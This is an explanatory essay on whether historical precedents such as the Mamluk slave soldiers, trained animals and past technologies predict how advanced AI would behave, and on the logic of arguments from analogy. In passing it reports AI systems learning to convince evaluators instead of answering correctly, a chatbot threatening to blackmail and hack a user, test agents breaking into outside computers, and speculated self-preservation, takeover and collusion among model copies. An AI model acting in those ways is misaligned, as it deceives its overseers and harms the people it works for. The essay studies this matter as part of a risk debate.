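# Does humanity's record with its own creations predict how advanced AI would behave?

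## The question and the arguments made from the past

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work and can carry out long tasks on its own. Several companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about how it would behave. Some expect a powerful and obedient tool, while others fear that it would escape its makers' control and might, at worst, wipe out humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that drew on more than 100 experts, reports that some specialists consider such a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad it could be.

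People usually predict behaviour from past behaviour, but advanced AI has no record yet. Today's weaker systems have a short one, which by 2026 included agents that broke into outside companies' computers during tests, but a more capable system may not behave as its predecessors did. Governments that act before there is more evidence may adopt rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed in the meantime, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". So both those who worry about advanced AI and those who do not turn to the older records of armies, companies, conquered peoples, animals and machines.

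Much of the argument concerns agents, which are things that choose actions in pursuit of goals, such as people, animals, companies and some AI systems. A made agent is one that people deliberately created, bred, trained or organised to serve a purpose. Sheepdogs and trading companies are made agents, but a hammer is not, because it does not choose its actions.

### Four arguments

The argument from made agents compares advanced AI to the agents people have often made to serve them. Some of those agents turned on their makers, as the Mamluks, the slave soldiers of Egypt's sultans, did in 1250. Advanced AI would also be a made agent, so it may turn on its makers too.

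The argument from unequal power is about which side is stronger, regardless of which side made the other. (1) Stronger groups and species have often harmed weaker ones that stood in their way or had something they wanted. (2) Advanced AI would be stronger than humans in the ways that matter, such as planning and invention. (3) So advanced AI may harm humans.

The argument from evolution compares trained AI to humans. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring whatever left the most descendants, yet most people do not try to leave as many as they can, and many use contraception. Developers shape AI in a roughly similar way, by repeatedly favouring whatever scores well. The conclusion is that a trained AI may not pursue what its developers trained it for.

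The argument from tools reaches the opposite conclusion. (1) Powerful technologies have remained tools in human hands. (2) People predicted disaster from many of them, and the disasters did not come. (3) AI is another powerful technology. (4) So AI will stay a tool, and the present warnings will turn out to be wrong, as the earlier ones did.

The conclusion of the first three arguments is that something may happen, while the conclusion of the argument from tools is that something will. A claim that something may happen is easy to defend but not very informative, because it can be true of even unlikely outcomes. Anyone basing a decision on one of these arguments needs to know how likely the outcome is, and the premises as they stand do not include that probability.

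People who make these arguments in public usually add premises of their own. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of current AI, told a conference in August 2025 that a smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. This premise supplies a motive, which the argument from unequal power otherwise lacks. Fortune (2025) reported that he also named a mother and her baby as the only model of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. If he is right that such cases are rare, the argument gains some force, though intelligent ministers have often served less intelligent kings, and the size of the gap in intelligence presumably matters. Hinton wants developers to follow the example of the mother and baby by giving AI something like a mother's care for people, instead of trying to dominate it.

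The argument from tools has a careful version and a blunt one, which comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that people own and control AI "like any other technology". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported his view that every new technology sets off a moral panic that it will destroy the world or society.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue carefully from the past in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarizes their argument as placing AI in the same line of technologies as electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that "we can and should remain in control of". The "should" is a recommendation, so it isn't evidence that people will follow it.

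Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, bases their case on a claim about causes rather than a tally of past technologies. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, that a long chain of decisions lies between a new capability and its effects, and that people can intervene at many points along the chain. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers. They likewise do not claim to see past the world they describe, so their claim is much weaker than "AI will stay a tool".

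Whether AI belongs in that lineage was still disputed in May 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a writer who grants that AI's economic effect so far looks like that of a normal technology, but argues that its emergent capabilities make its dangers fundamentally different from those of earlier technologies, citing cyberattacks and biological risks.

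### How developers make an AI system

Each argument relies on a premise about what AI is: an agent that someone made, a stronger party, the product of something like selection, or a tool. Judging those premises requires some knowledge of how developers make AI.

Current AI systems learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules that programmers wrote out. Developers start with a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called "weights". In the first stage, pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound from across the internet, and a procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. A language model is typically trained to predict the next word of human-written text. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on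 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal about the world and how people write, but developers have not yet shaped it into an assistant.

That happens in post-training. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's outputs and adjust the weights to make the kind of outputs people prefer more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also give the model tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward it for getting them right. The reward is a number used to make further changes to the weights, and the term does not imply that the system enjoys anything.

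The reward only approximates what the developers want, and Bengio and colleagues describe two experiments in which the difference mattered. In one, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems got better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at answering correctly. In the other, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that location had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which one the agent had learned to do. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its makers did not intend and would reject.

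Misalignment is hard to detect by examining a system's weights directly. There are billions or trillions of them, and in the research up to December 2025 that Bengio and colleagues surveyed, scientists often could not trace how a given input led to a given output. This is a large part of why people turn to historical cases such as the Mamluks, which would be unnecessary if engineers could tell from the weights how a system would act in a new situation.

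A trained model by itself only turns an input into an output. To make it an agent, developers add software, called "scaffolding", that gives it a memory and tools such as a web browser, and lets it repeatedly plan a step, take it and check the result. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system works towards it with much less supervision than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Calling such a system an agent describes what it does, but leaves open whether it is conscious or has goals in the way a person has them.

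The same model can be used in both a translation tool and an agent that runs a software project. The premise that AI is a technology like any other is easier to accept for the translation tool. It also holds for the agent in the sense that people built it and can switch it off, but unlike electricity or a car, the agent plans its own next steps.

### Disposition, capability and outcome

A precedent might be evidence about AI's disposition (what it would tend to do), its capability (what it could do), or the outcome (what would happen to people as a result). It can easily be evidence about one of these and not the others. Bengio and colleagues make a similar division in their analysis of loss of control, which they say requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity.

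They also report a case that shows why the division matters. An early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them. Nobody had intended it to produce such messages, so the episode is some evidence about disposition, though only that version's. It is not evidence that the chatbot could have hacked anyone, and it doesn't settle what would have happened if the chatbot had been able to, since that depends on which other systems it could reach and what it had permission to do there. Historical cases divide in the same way. The conquistadors' defeat of much larger empires is evidence of what a small group can do, but hardly any evidence of what an AI would be inclined to do.

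Even an accurate forecast of AI's capabilities can miss its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI's progress up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor judge that he was strikingly accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society, and they add that he conceded the point. They are his opponents in this debate, but they give examples of surprises in both directions. The AI manipulation of elections that many people had thought imminent did not happen, while most observers were unprepared for the delusions that some users developed in long conversations with chatbots. These examples weaken the argument from tools, because its second premise counts only the predicted disasters that never came, when it should also count the harms that nobody predicted.

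Sorted this way, the four arguments conflict less than they seem to. The arguments from made agents and from evolution are mainly about disposition. The argument from unequal power is about capability and outcome, so it needs a separate premise about disposition, which Hinton supplies with his two subgoals. The argument from tools is mostly about outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend, and that keeping control does not look especially hard. Someone could accept that trained systems will often be misaligned and still agree with them. The disagreement would then be about locks, permissions and supervision, and the history of human evolution would have little bearing on it.

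### Analogies and reference classes

People use the past to argue about AI in two main ways. The first is analogy, in which they expect an unknown case (the target) to resemble a known one (the source) in one respect because the two are alike in others. In an interview reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton compared humanity to the owner of a cute cub who cannot be sure that it will not want to kill when it grows up. Here the tiger is the source and AI is the target. Hinton offered the comparison as a way to grasp the danger emotionally, and it does not yield a probability. He also estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over, which he called a "wild guess".

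Someone who wanted a firmer number for tigers could list all the hand-raised tigers and count how many attacked their keepers. The list would be a reference class, a set of past cases used to forecast a new case that is treated as one of the same kind. The share of tigers that attacked would be the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the class. A keeper who relied on that rate, and set aside how gentle this particular cub seemed, would be taking the outside view, which means forecasting from similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand. The choice of class is fairly obvious for tigers, but advanced AI could be classed with made agents or with technologies, and the two classes may have very different base rates.

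Any reference class must include only events that happened. That rules out the stories that have most shaped what people expect of artificial beings: the golem of Jewish legend, a clay servant that runs amok in some tellings; Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*; and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which manufactured workers destroy mankind. Fortune (2023) groups *Frankenstein* with *The Terminator* as tales of technology turning against its human master, but an author chose the ending of each, so adding more such stories would not change the base rate. A warning's resemblance to fiction does not count against it either. Andreessen dismisses killer robots as something out of the movies, but a film is not evidence about whether the events it depicts will happen.

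## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

In an argument from analogy, a source, S, resembles a target, T, in some known respects. S also has a further feature, Q, so we infer that T probably has Q too, or something like it. In Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, Q is the danger that the cub will want to kill once it grows up.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable set of rules for valid analogical inferences.

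Arguments from analogy have led to real discoveries. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S shape, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. The analogy was his reason for running those tests, and doctors could then rely on the results when judging whether the drug worked. Nobody can yet run comparable tests on advanced AI, so people who argue about it often use the analogy both as a reason to investigate a conclusion and as a reason to believe it.

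### Why counting similarities fails

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they were home to living creatures. The similarities he listed are real, but nobody has found life on any of those planets.

One way to judge an argument from analogy is to count the known properties that two things share. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that if they share nine out of ten, there is a 0.9 probability that they share the next one. He nevertheless rejected Reid's argument because astronomers knew too little about the planets for the known properties to be a good guide to the rest.

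Mill's method has trouble even when people know a great deal. There is no correct number of properties to count. Orbiting the Sun and receiving its light could count as one similarity between Earth and Mars or two, and anyone could add that both planets are round, rocky and heavier than the Moon. The list is also never a random sample, because advocates of an analogy look for similarities and critics look for differences.

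Many similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same holds for congruent segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that congruent segments do.

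A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Today's frozen Mars resembles those lakes more closely than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars. Counting similarities is therefore not enough to judge an analogy, because a similarity can make the inferred property more or less likely.

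### Links within the source

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 setting out an analogy in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. The table below is for Hinton's tiger analogy.

| | Tiger cub (source) | Advanced AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Grows stronger than its keeper | Would match or exceed skilled humans at most intellectual work |
| Similarity | The keeper cannot read its intentions | Developers often cannot trace why a system gives a particular output |
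| Difference | Has the instincts of a hunter | Learns from human-written text and people's judgements |
| Difference | The keeper cannot rewire its brain | Developers can adjust its weights |
| Unknown | Gentleness in a cub may not last | Good behaviour may or may not last as systems become more capable |
| Conclusion | May kill its keeper | May harm people |

The similarities are called the positive analogy, and the differences are called the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share. Q, the feature being inferred, always starts in the neutral analogy, because if people already knew whether the target had it, they would not need the argument.

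Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and the relations within a column vertical. A horizontal relation is a likeness, such as the one between the tiger's strength and AI's abilities. A vertical relation connects facts about the same thing, as when a tiger's hunting instincts cause it to attack. Reid gave many horizontal relations, but he never established a vertical one between, say, having a moon and supporting life.

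The vertical relations, which link a tiger's traits to its attacks, show where the tiger analogy is weak. A tiger's strength explains why an attack would be deadly, and its instincts explain why it would attack at all. AI may come to share the strength, but it has no hunting ancestors from which to inherit the instincts, so the tiger is better evidence about what a powerful AI could do than about what it would tend to do. Hinton's two subgoals would supply the missing motive, but the claim that AI would have them would be just as plausible, or implausible, if there were no tigers.

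Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also rejected any analogy whose target is known to lack a property essential to the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. On her view, the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

The causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this attraction, but they had always occurred together in the laboratory, which gave him enough reason to propose an experiment.

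Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, therefore allows other kinds of link, including statistical patterns and mathematical proofs. He has two tests for an analogy. First, the arguer must state clearly how the shared features are linked to Q in the source. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it.

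One of Bartha's examples starts from the fact that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. By analogy, the cube might have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Bartha's first test requires a proof of the fact about rectangles. One proof uses the fact that positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. A rectangle with sides *a* and *b* has an area of *ab*, and a fixed perimeter fixes *a* + *b*, so the area is largest when *a* = *b*.

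The second test is whether this reasoning still works in three dimensions. A box with sides *a*, *b* and *c* has faces of area *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. If the surface area is fixed, the sum of these three areas is fixed too, and their product is (*abc*)², the square of the volume. So the volume is largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but none of the differences affects the proof.

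Historical analogies are never this neat, because nobody can prove why a revolt happened. Passing Bartha's tests shows only that an analogy's conclusion deserves investigation, not that it is probable. Bartha wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, so its criticisms of rival theories come from someone with his own theory to defend, but readers can check its examples without accepting that theory.

### Facts about the target

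John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks the search for general tests is a mistake. In his view, a good analogy relies on a particular fact that covers both the source and the target, and people have to investigate to find it.

Norton's example is Galileo, who saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, sunrise lights mountain peaks before the ground below, so Galileo concluded that the Moon had mountains and made a reasonable estimate of their height. According to Norton, the inference was sound because light and shadow work the same way in both places. Anyone who knows that can infer the mountains from the points of light, and the comparison with Earth is mostly a convenient way to explain the reasoning.

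Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones. But he objects that the fact Norton's approach requires is often what the investigators are trying to discover. Reid, for instance, needed to judge his argument before he knew what makes a planet habitable, and Norton's approach would have given him no way to do so.

Precedents for AI are more like Reid's analogy than Galileo's. If researchers showed that trained AI systems form lasting interests of their own and act on them whenever they have the means, that would be the kind of fact Norton asks for, and nobody would need the Mamluks to make the case. Researchers have not shown this for AI in general, so the Mamluks can suggest what to investigate in AI systems but cannot replace that investigation.

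### Surface likeness

Dedre Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University, defines an analogy in *Analogy* (2025) as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of an electric circuit and a plumbing system. A wire doesn't look much like a water pipe, but the voltage difference along the wire is proportional to the current, just as the pressure difference along the pipe is proportional to the flow of water.

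People are better at judging such relations than at remembering cases that share them. In memory experiments by Gentner and her colleagues, a new story mostly reminded people of earlier stories with similar characters and objects. But when they compared the stories side by side, they judged those with the same underlying plot to be better matches.

Surface resemblance affects which precedents people bring to the debate about AI. A robot with arms and legs calls to mind a soldier or a slave, while a program running on a server may not, even if its relation to its owner is the same. Even someone trying to be fair could end up with a lopsided set of precedents, because the cases that look different never came to mind.

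Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, criticized reasoning from likeness more broadly in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), comparing it to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. A computer chip and an abacus can both add, he wrote, but the chip adds because its designers understood addition well enough to arrange transistors that carry it out, not because it resembles an abacus. By his account, it would work just as well if no abacus had ever existed. He advised asking how a thing works inside instead of what it looks like.

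Yudkowsky's main example "has aged poorly", as a later commenter remarked. He mocked people who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it was "massively parallel" and interconnected, like a brain, and called this "science by voodoo doll". Neural networks now underlie the AI systems that hold conversations and write software. He also wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how their algorithm would produce intelligence, but developers have since built very capable systems whose workings they often cannot trace.

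He was still right that resembling a brain in one respect does not guarantee that a network will think. But a weak argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it, and the likeness he dismissed as superficial may have been one that mattered.

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, the economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky about the future of AI, rejected the division into surface and deep features because whether a feature is relevant depends on the question. Someone choosing wall art can sensibly compare a hammer to a mask, because both have texture and colour, but that comparison is useless for working out how much the hammer will weigh down a toolkit. Hanson added that the creation of designed minds will differ in its details from everything before it, but that we can still learn about it from earlier events.

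Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which features of the past matter for AI. Hanson favoured the patterns that economists find in innovation and growth, and regarded the arrival of humans, farming and industry as relevantly similar to that of machine minds. His point about the hammer doesn't establish this similarity, since economic growth may be a good guide to how fast AI changes the world but not to whether it obeys.

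### Three questions to ask of a precedent

Bartha's two tests, together with Norton's insistence on facts, suggest three questions for any precedent about AI:

1. What caused the outcome in the source?
2. Is that cause present in AI?
3. What in AI might block it?

The same questions apply to reassuring precedents. Electricity, for example, has stayed under human control. One possible cause is that it does not choose its actions. AI agents do, so if that is the cause, the precedent is a poor guide to them. Another possible cause is that people could intervene at many points between the invention and its effects, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor argue about AI. People could well be able to intervene with AI agents too, though an agent that worked too fast for them to follow, or hid what it was doing, might prevent this.

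As this example shows, the first question is often the hardest. The history of electricity fits both explanations, which have different implications for AI. Historians also disagree about the causes of most revolts. A precedent is strongest when its cause is well established, and someone unsure of the cause should be at least as unsure of what the precedent implies.

Answering the second and third questions requires knowledge of AI itself. Someone who answers them by pointing to another resemblance has only added a second analogy, and must explain its cause too.

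### The case against AI risk analogies

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people concerned about AI should largely stop relying on analogies. He collected ten examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that building AI was "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, mentioned on a podcast the comparison to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult.

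Barnett accepts that analogies can explain an unfamiliar idea or convey how someone sees a problem. He objects to treating them as evidence, mainly because people choose them selectively. He writes that Cotra could have picked a golden retriever instead of a chimpanzee, and he suspects she didn't because a retriever would have undermined her thesis. He also asks why people compare AI training to human evolution rather than to what a person learns in one lifetime.

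Barnett also thinks a vivid comparison gives listeners a "detailed-yet-false picture", even when the speaker meant only one narrow point. Comparing AI to an alien, for example, may lead them to picture something that shares no history with us and is hostile, as aliens often are in films. This worry is plausible, but Barnett gives only his own impression of the effect and doesn't measure what listeners take away.

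Barnett's last complaint is that people who worry about AI apply a double standard. They readily find fault with comparisons to toasters or Google Maps. Cotra, for example, observed that programmers thought about what Google Maps should look like and wrote code to match, whereas nobody produces modern AI that way. Barnett agrees with her, but wants people to examine the comparison to chimpanzees just as closely.

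The three questions provide some of that scrutiny, and they suggest that the chimpanzee and the retriever are not interchangeable as analogies. A pet chimpanzee can be dangerous because it is strong and a kind upbringing does not remove a wild ape's aggression. A retriever is gentle largely because people bred its ancestors for gentleness over many generations. AI developers also favour the behaviour they like, so the retriever is the better match on this point.

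Selecting for good behavior may not produce it if people can't judge the behavior accurately. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more accurate. A dog breeder is much more intelligent than the dog and can usually tell if it bites. The retriever is therefore encouraging evidence about training in general, but less informative about a system that can mislead its trainers.

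Several readers defended analogies. David Manheim replied to Barnett that we have little else to reason from when the technology doesn't exist yet, since we lack a good theory of how even current language models think. Barnett had described his expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, in which AIs would be "born directly into our society" and fill human-shaped roles. Manheim called this kind of reasoning analogy "with extra steps", because it hides the comparison. Other readers noticed that the word "born" makes AIs sound like children.

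Barnett had labelled that passage a picture, not an argument, so he was not contradicting himself. He also never asked people to give up analogies entirely. But Manheim was right to point out that he did not supply a detailed model of AI to replace them. Even if people cannot think about anything without analogies, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter believes, that would not make any particular analogy good evidence.

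Another reader, Chris Leong, recommended using analogies in pairs. He said that someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee should also give a plausible comparison that points the other way, then explain why the first is better or where AI falls between the two. He thought the podcast had done this reasonably well, since Cotra's host had brought up the comparison of AI to a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that the host had picked a weak version of the opposing view, because informed optimists do not think of AI as being like Google Maps. If so, pairing guards against bias only when the second analogy is one the other side would choose.

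Leong also defended the chimpanzee analogy on narrower grounds. He wrote that many people assume developers could produce a moral AI by treating it well, as good parents treat a child. He offered the chimpanzee as a reminder that a creature can respond to kindness when young and still be dangerous later. Barnett replied that this shows only that appearances can deceive, and that he saw no strong reason to think they do with AI.

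### Possibility and probability

Leong and Barnett were both right, because they were discussing different conclusions. A single chimpanzee that attacks a kind owner refutes the claim that any creature raised with kindness will be safe. It doesn't matter that the arguer chose the chimpanzee selectively, or that a million retrievers never hurt anyone, because the claim covers every creature. An analogy used this way is an existence proof, which shows that something can happen by giving a case in which it did.

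A single example can refute a universal claim even if it has little in common with AI. The Mamluks were human soldiers, but they still refute the claim that made agents never turn on their makers, so anyone who was confident in AI on that basis needs another reason. Likewise, a clever minister who serves a dull king loyally for life refutes the pessimist's claim that the more intelligent party always takes control.

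But refuting a universal claim does not prove that the outcome is possible for AI. The Mamluks show that some made agents can revolt, although AI might lack whatever made them able or willing to do so. An example from AI requires no analogy. The video-game agent that ran past the coin proves that training can produce a system that does something other than what its developers wanted, but it does not prove that a system could overthrow anyone.

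The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between using an analogy to argue that a hypothesis is worth taking seriously and using one to argue that it has some degree of probability. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravity inside itself. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. Many hypotheses fitted what people knew at the time, and the analogy gave physicists a reason to investigate this one, even without an estimate of how probable it was.

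A precedent for AI can often justify research if its cause is reasonably clear, could be present in AI, and faces no obstacle that would obviously stop it. This is particularly true when the possible harm is large, though meeting these conditions doesn't show that the harm is likely.

A probability requires an estimate for each of the three questions. Suppose, for illustration, that some cause led to a revolt in 20% of the past cases where it was present. Suppose also that the cause has a 50% chance of being present in advanced AI and, if it is present, a 50% chance that nothing will block it. If the cause would be as strong in AI as it was in the past, the chance of a revolt by this route is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. If the cause had led to a revolt in only 0.2% of past cases, the chance would be 0.05%. The existence proof would hold in both cases, since it needs only one past revolt.

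A striking example doesn't show what percentage of past cases are like it. Barnett writes that to estimate that percentage, people would have to search for all the relevant examples, including those that spoil the image they want to create.

Even a sound analogy may add less to a probability than it seems to. In the standard Bayesian account, evidence supports a hypothesis if adding it to everything else one knows makes the hypothesis more probable. Someone who already had the Mamluks in mind when they first judged AI to be dangerous has no reason to raise that estimate when a speaker mentions them. They would need to learn something new, such as why the Mamluks revolted or how many similar armies stayed loyal.

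## Slave soldiers, companies and other made agents that turned on their makers

Al-Salih Ayyub became sultan of Egypt in 1240. He belonged to the Ayyubids, the family of Saladin, whose members ruled Egypt and Syria and often fought one another. His father had removed him from the succession, a relative had seized Damascus from him, his army had deserted, and a cousin had imprisoned him for months. He had good reason to distrust almost everyone who might fight for him, so he bought slave soldiers, as many rulers in the region did, to have troops who would serve him and not a rival.

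Al-Salih faced a version of the principal-agent problem in economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent and wants the agent to serve the principal's interests. But the agent has interests too, and usually knows things the principal doesn't. A patient, for example, can't easily tell whether a surgeon recommended an operation for the sake of the fee. Principals can choose their agents carefully, watch them, reward good service, or try to change what the agents want. Rulers who bought slave soldiers put unusual effort into changing what the soldiers wanted.

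### How a sultan made his soldiers

In the Middle East Forum's *Military Slaves*, the historian Daniel Pipes describes how military slavery generally worked. Rulers bought boys from outside the Muslim world, preferably at about twelve and no later than seventeen. A boy that age had already learned some of his people's fighting skills but was young enough to mould. He usually arrived without knowing the language, so he depended entirely on his master and fellow slaves. He converted to Islam and spent five to eight years in training meant to make him skilled and loyal. The Arabic word for such a soldier was *mamluk*, or "owned", but the best could become emirs, who commanded troops and belonged to the ruling elite.

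Two rules were supposed to stop mamluks from building up hereditary power. A mamluk's sons grew up as free Muslims, and Islamic law forbade enslaving them, so they could not follow him into the corps. The sultan also paid his officers by granting them the right to collect revenue from a piece of land, and the grant was supposed to return to him when the holder died. The second rule may not have held. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (Lev, 2023) cites a medieval chronicler who claimed that al-Salih let a dead mamluk's son or comrade inherit the grant, though Lev finds other claims by the same writer untenable.

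Even if al-Salih had enforced both rules, they would only have stopped a mamluk from founding a rival family. The mamluks could still have acted together, and al-Salih made that easier. Muslim rulers of the time usually mixed ethnic groups in their armies and administrations so that no group could dominate. Levanoni writes in *Shajar al-Durr*, a study of al-Salih's wife, that al-Salih broke with this custom by buying large numbers of Turks and giving them high positions. By 1241 most of his emirs had come from his own mamluks. His best-known regiment was the Bahriyya, which later produced several sultans.

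Lev's sources don't support much of the Mamluk story that some people offer as a precedent for an AI takeover, in which al-Salih bought a thousand boys as sultan, housed them on an island in the Nile, and enjoyed their perfect obedience until he died. In them, he bought the thousand (or 400 or 500, depending on the chronicler) about ten years before his reign, when he was still his father's heir. The two chroniclers closest to the events don't connect the regiment to the island.

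The mamluks' perfect obedience is also doubtful. Lev relies on a chronicler who wrote that most of al-Salih's mamluks abandoned him after he lost Damascus, but Levanoni writes that they stayed when his army deserted. If Lev is right, al-Salih kept relying on mamluks even after most of his own had abandoned him, which Lev finds hard to explain.

### The killing of Turanshah

In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt with a crusading army. Al-Salih died during the invasion that November at al-Mansura, a town in the Nile delta. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, was a former slave who had run the kingdom when he was away on campaign. She and the eunuch in charge of his mamluks hid his death and sent for his son Turanshah, who was living far to the north.

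A new sultan normally brought in his own men and pushed out his father's. Levanoni thinks the widow and the mamluks hoped to avoid this by helping Turanshah to the throne, so that he would depend on them. Al-Salih had unintentionally given them the means to run the state without him by receiving only his top officials in person and having everyone else address him through courtiers.

In February 1250 a force of 1,400 French cavalry broke into al-Mansura, scattered through its streets and was destroyed. The chronicler Ibn Wasil credited al-Salih's mamluks with the victory. Lev once accepted this account but now doubts it, because no other source confirms it and Ibn Wasil was trying to present the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs.

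Turanshah reached al-Mansura that month and began giving posts to his own followers. Levanoni reports that when Turanshah was drunk, he would slice the tips off candles with his sword, naming one of his father's emirs with each stroke and promising to do the same to them. In early May his father's mamluks murdered him at Shajar al-Durr's instigation. Chroniclers may have exaggerated his foolishness to excuse the murder. Lev points out that Turanshah had acted like a capable politician on his way through Damascus, where he rewarded the local emirs and freed his father's prisoners.

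The Bahriyya did not take power immediately after the murder. Shajar al-Durr ruled for three months, then gave way to Aybak, an emir she had married. For a time the official ruler was a six-year-old Ayyubid prince, which made the change look less abrupt. In 1254 Aybak had the Bahriyya's leader killed, and most of the regiment fled to Syria, where it served the Ayyubid princes it had recently fought. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak murdered in 1257 and was killed soon afterwards. Baybars, who had led the exiled Bahriyya, became sultan only in 1260, after conspiring to kill the sultan who had let him return.

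The regiment's members then dominated Egypt for the rest of the century, and their descendants ruled for most of the next, according to Linda Northrup's chapter in Petry (2008), *The Bahrī Mamlūk sultanate, 1250–1390*. So hereditary power entered the Mamluks' own state too. *The mamlūks in Egypt and Syria* (2010) describes Sultan Barquq's 1382 coup as restoring a sultanate without a dynasty, and Levanoni (2009), in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate*, finds that the Mamluks were ambiguous about the rules of succession.

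Until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, the Mamluks controlled their own recruitment. They bought foreign boys and trained them as soldiers, and the next generation of rulers came mostly from these recruits. This is an unusually close parallel to AI systems that might train their own successors without human supervision.

### Which of the causes could apply to AI

The events of 1250 suggest four possible causes: the Ayyubids could not easily do without the mamluks, the mamluks were loyal to one another, the sultan's death left a gap in authority, and his son threatened to remove them.

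Lev argues that mamluks (slave soldiers) were too few to decide battles, and that most Ayyubid soldiers were born free. The mamluks mattered because they held positions of command. An AI system could become hard to remove in the same way if a government or company let it handle most of its decisions and communications. This could happen even if the system did not want anything, because the people who relied on it would create the dependence. They could limit the danger by keeping staff who were able to do the work themselves, though that would cost money and competitors might not do the same.

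The mamluks seem to have been loyal enough to one another to commit a murder together, but not to maintain a stable government. Levanoni traces that loyalty to their shared origin as Turks from the steppes, and a common upbringing presumably helped. Lev, who calls them "rootless desperados", sees fragmented groups of men looking out for themselves. AI systems have no shared homeland or childhood, but thousands of copies of one model would have the same weights. If one copy had a harmful goal, the others might well have it too and could cooperate without any affection for each other.

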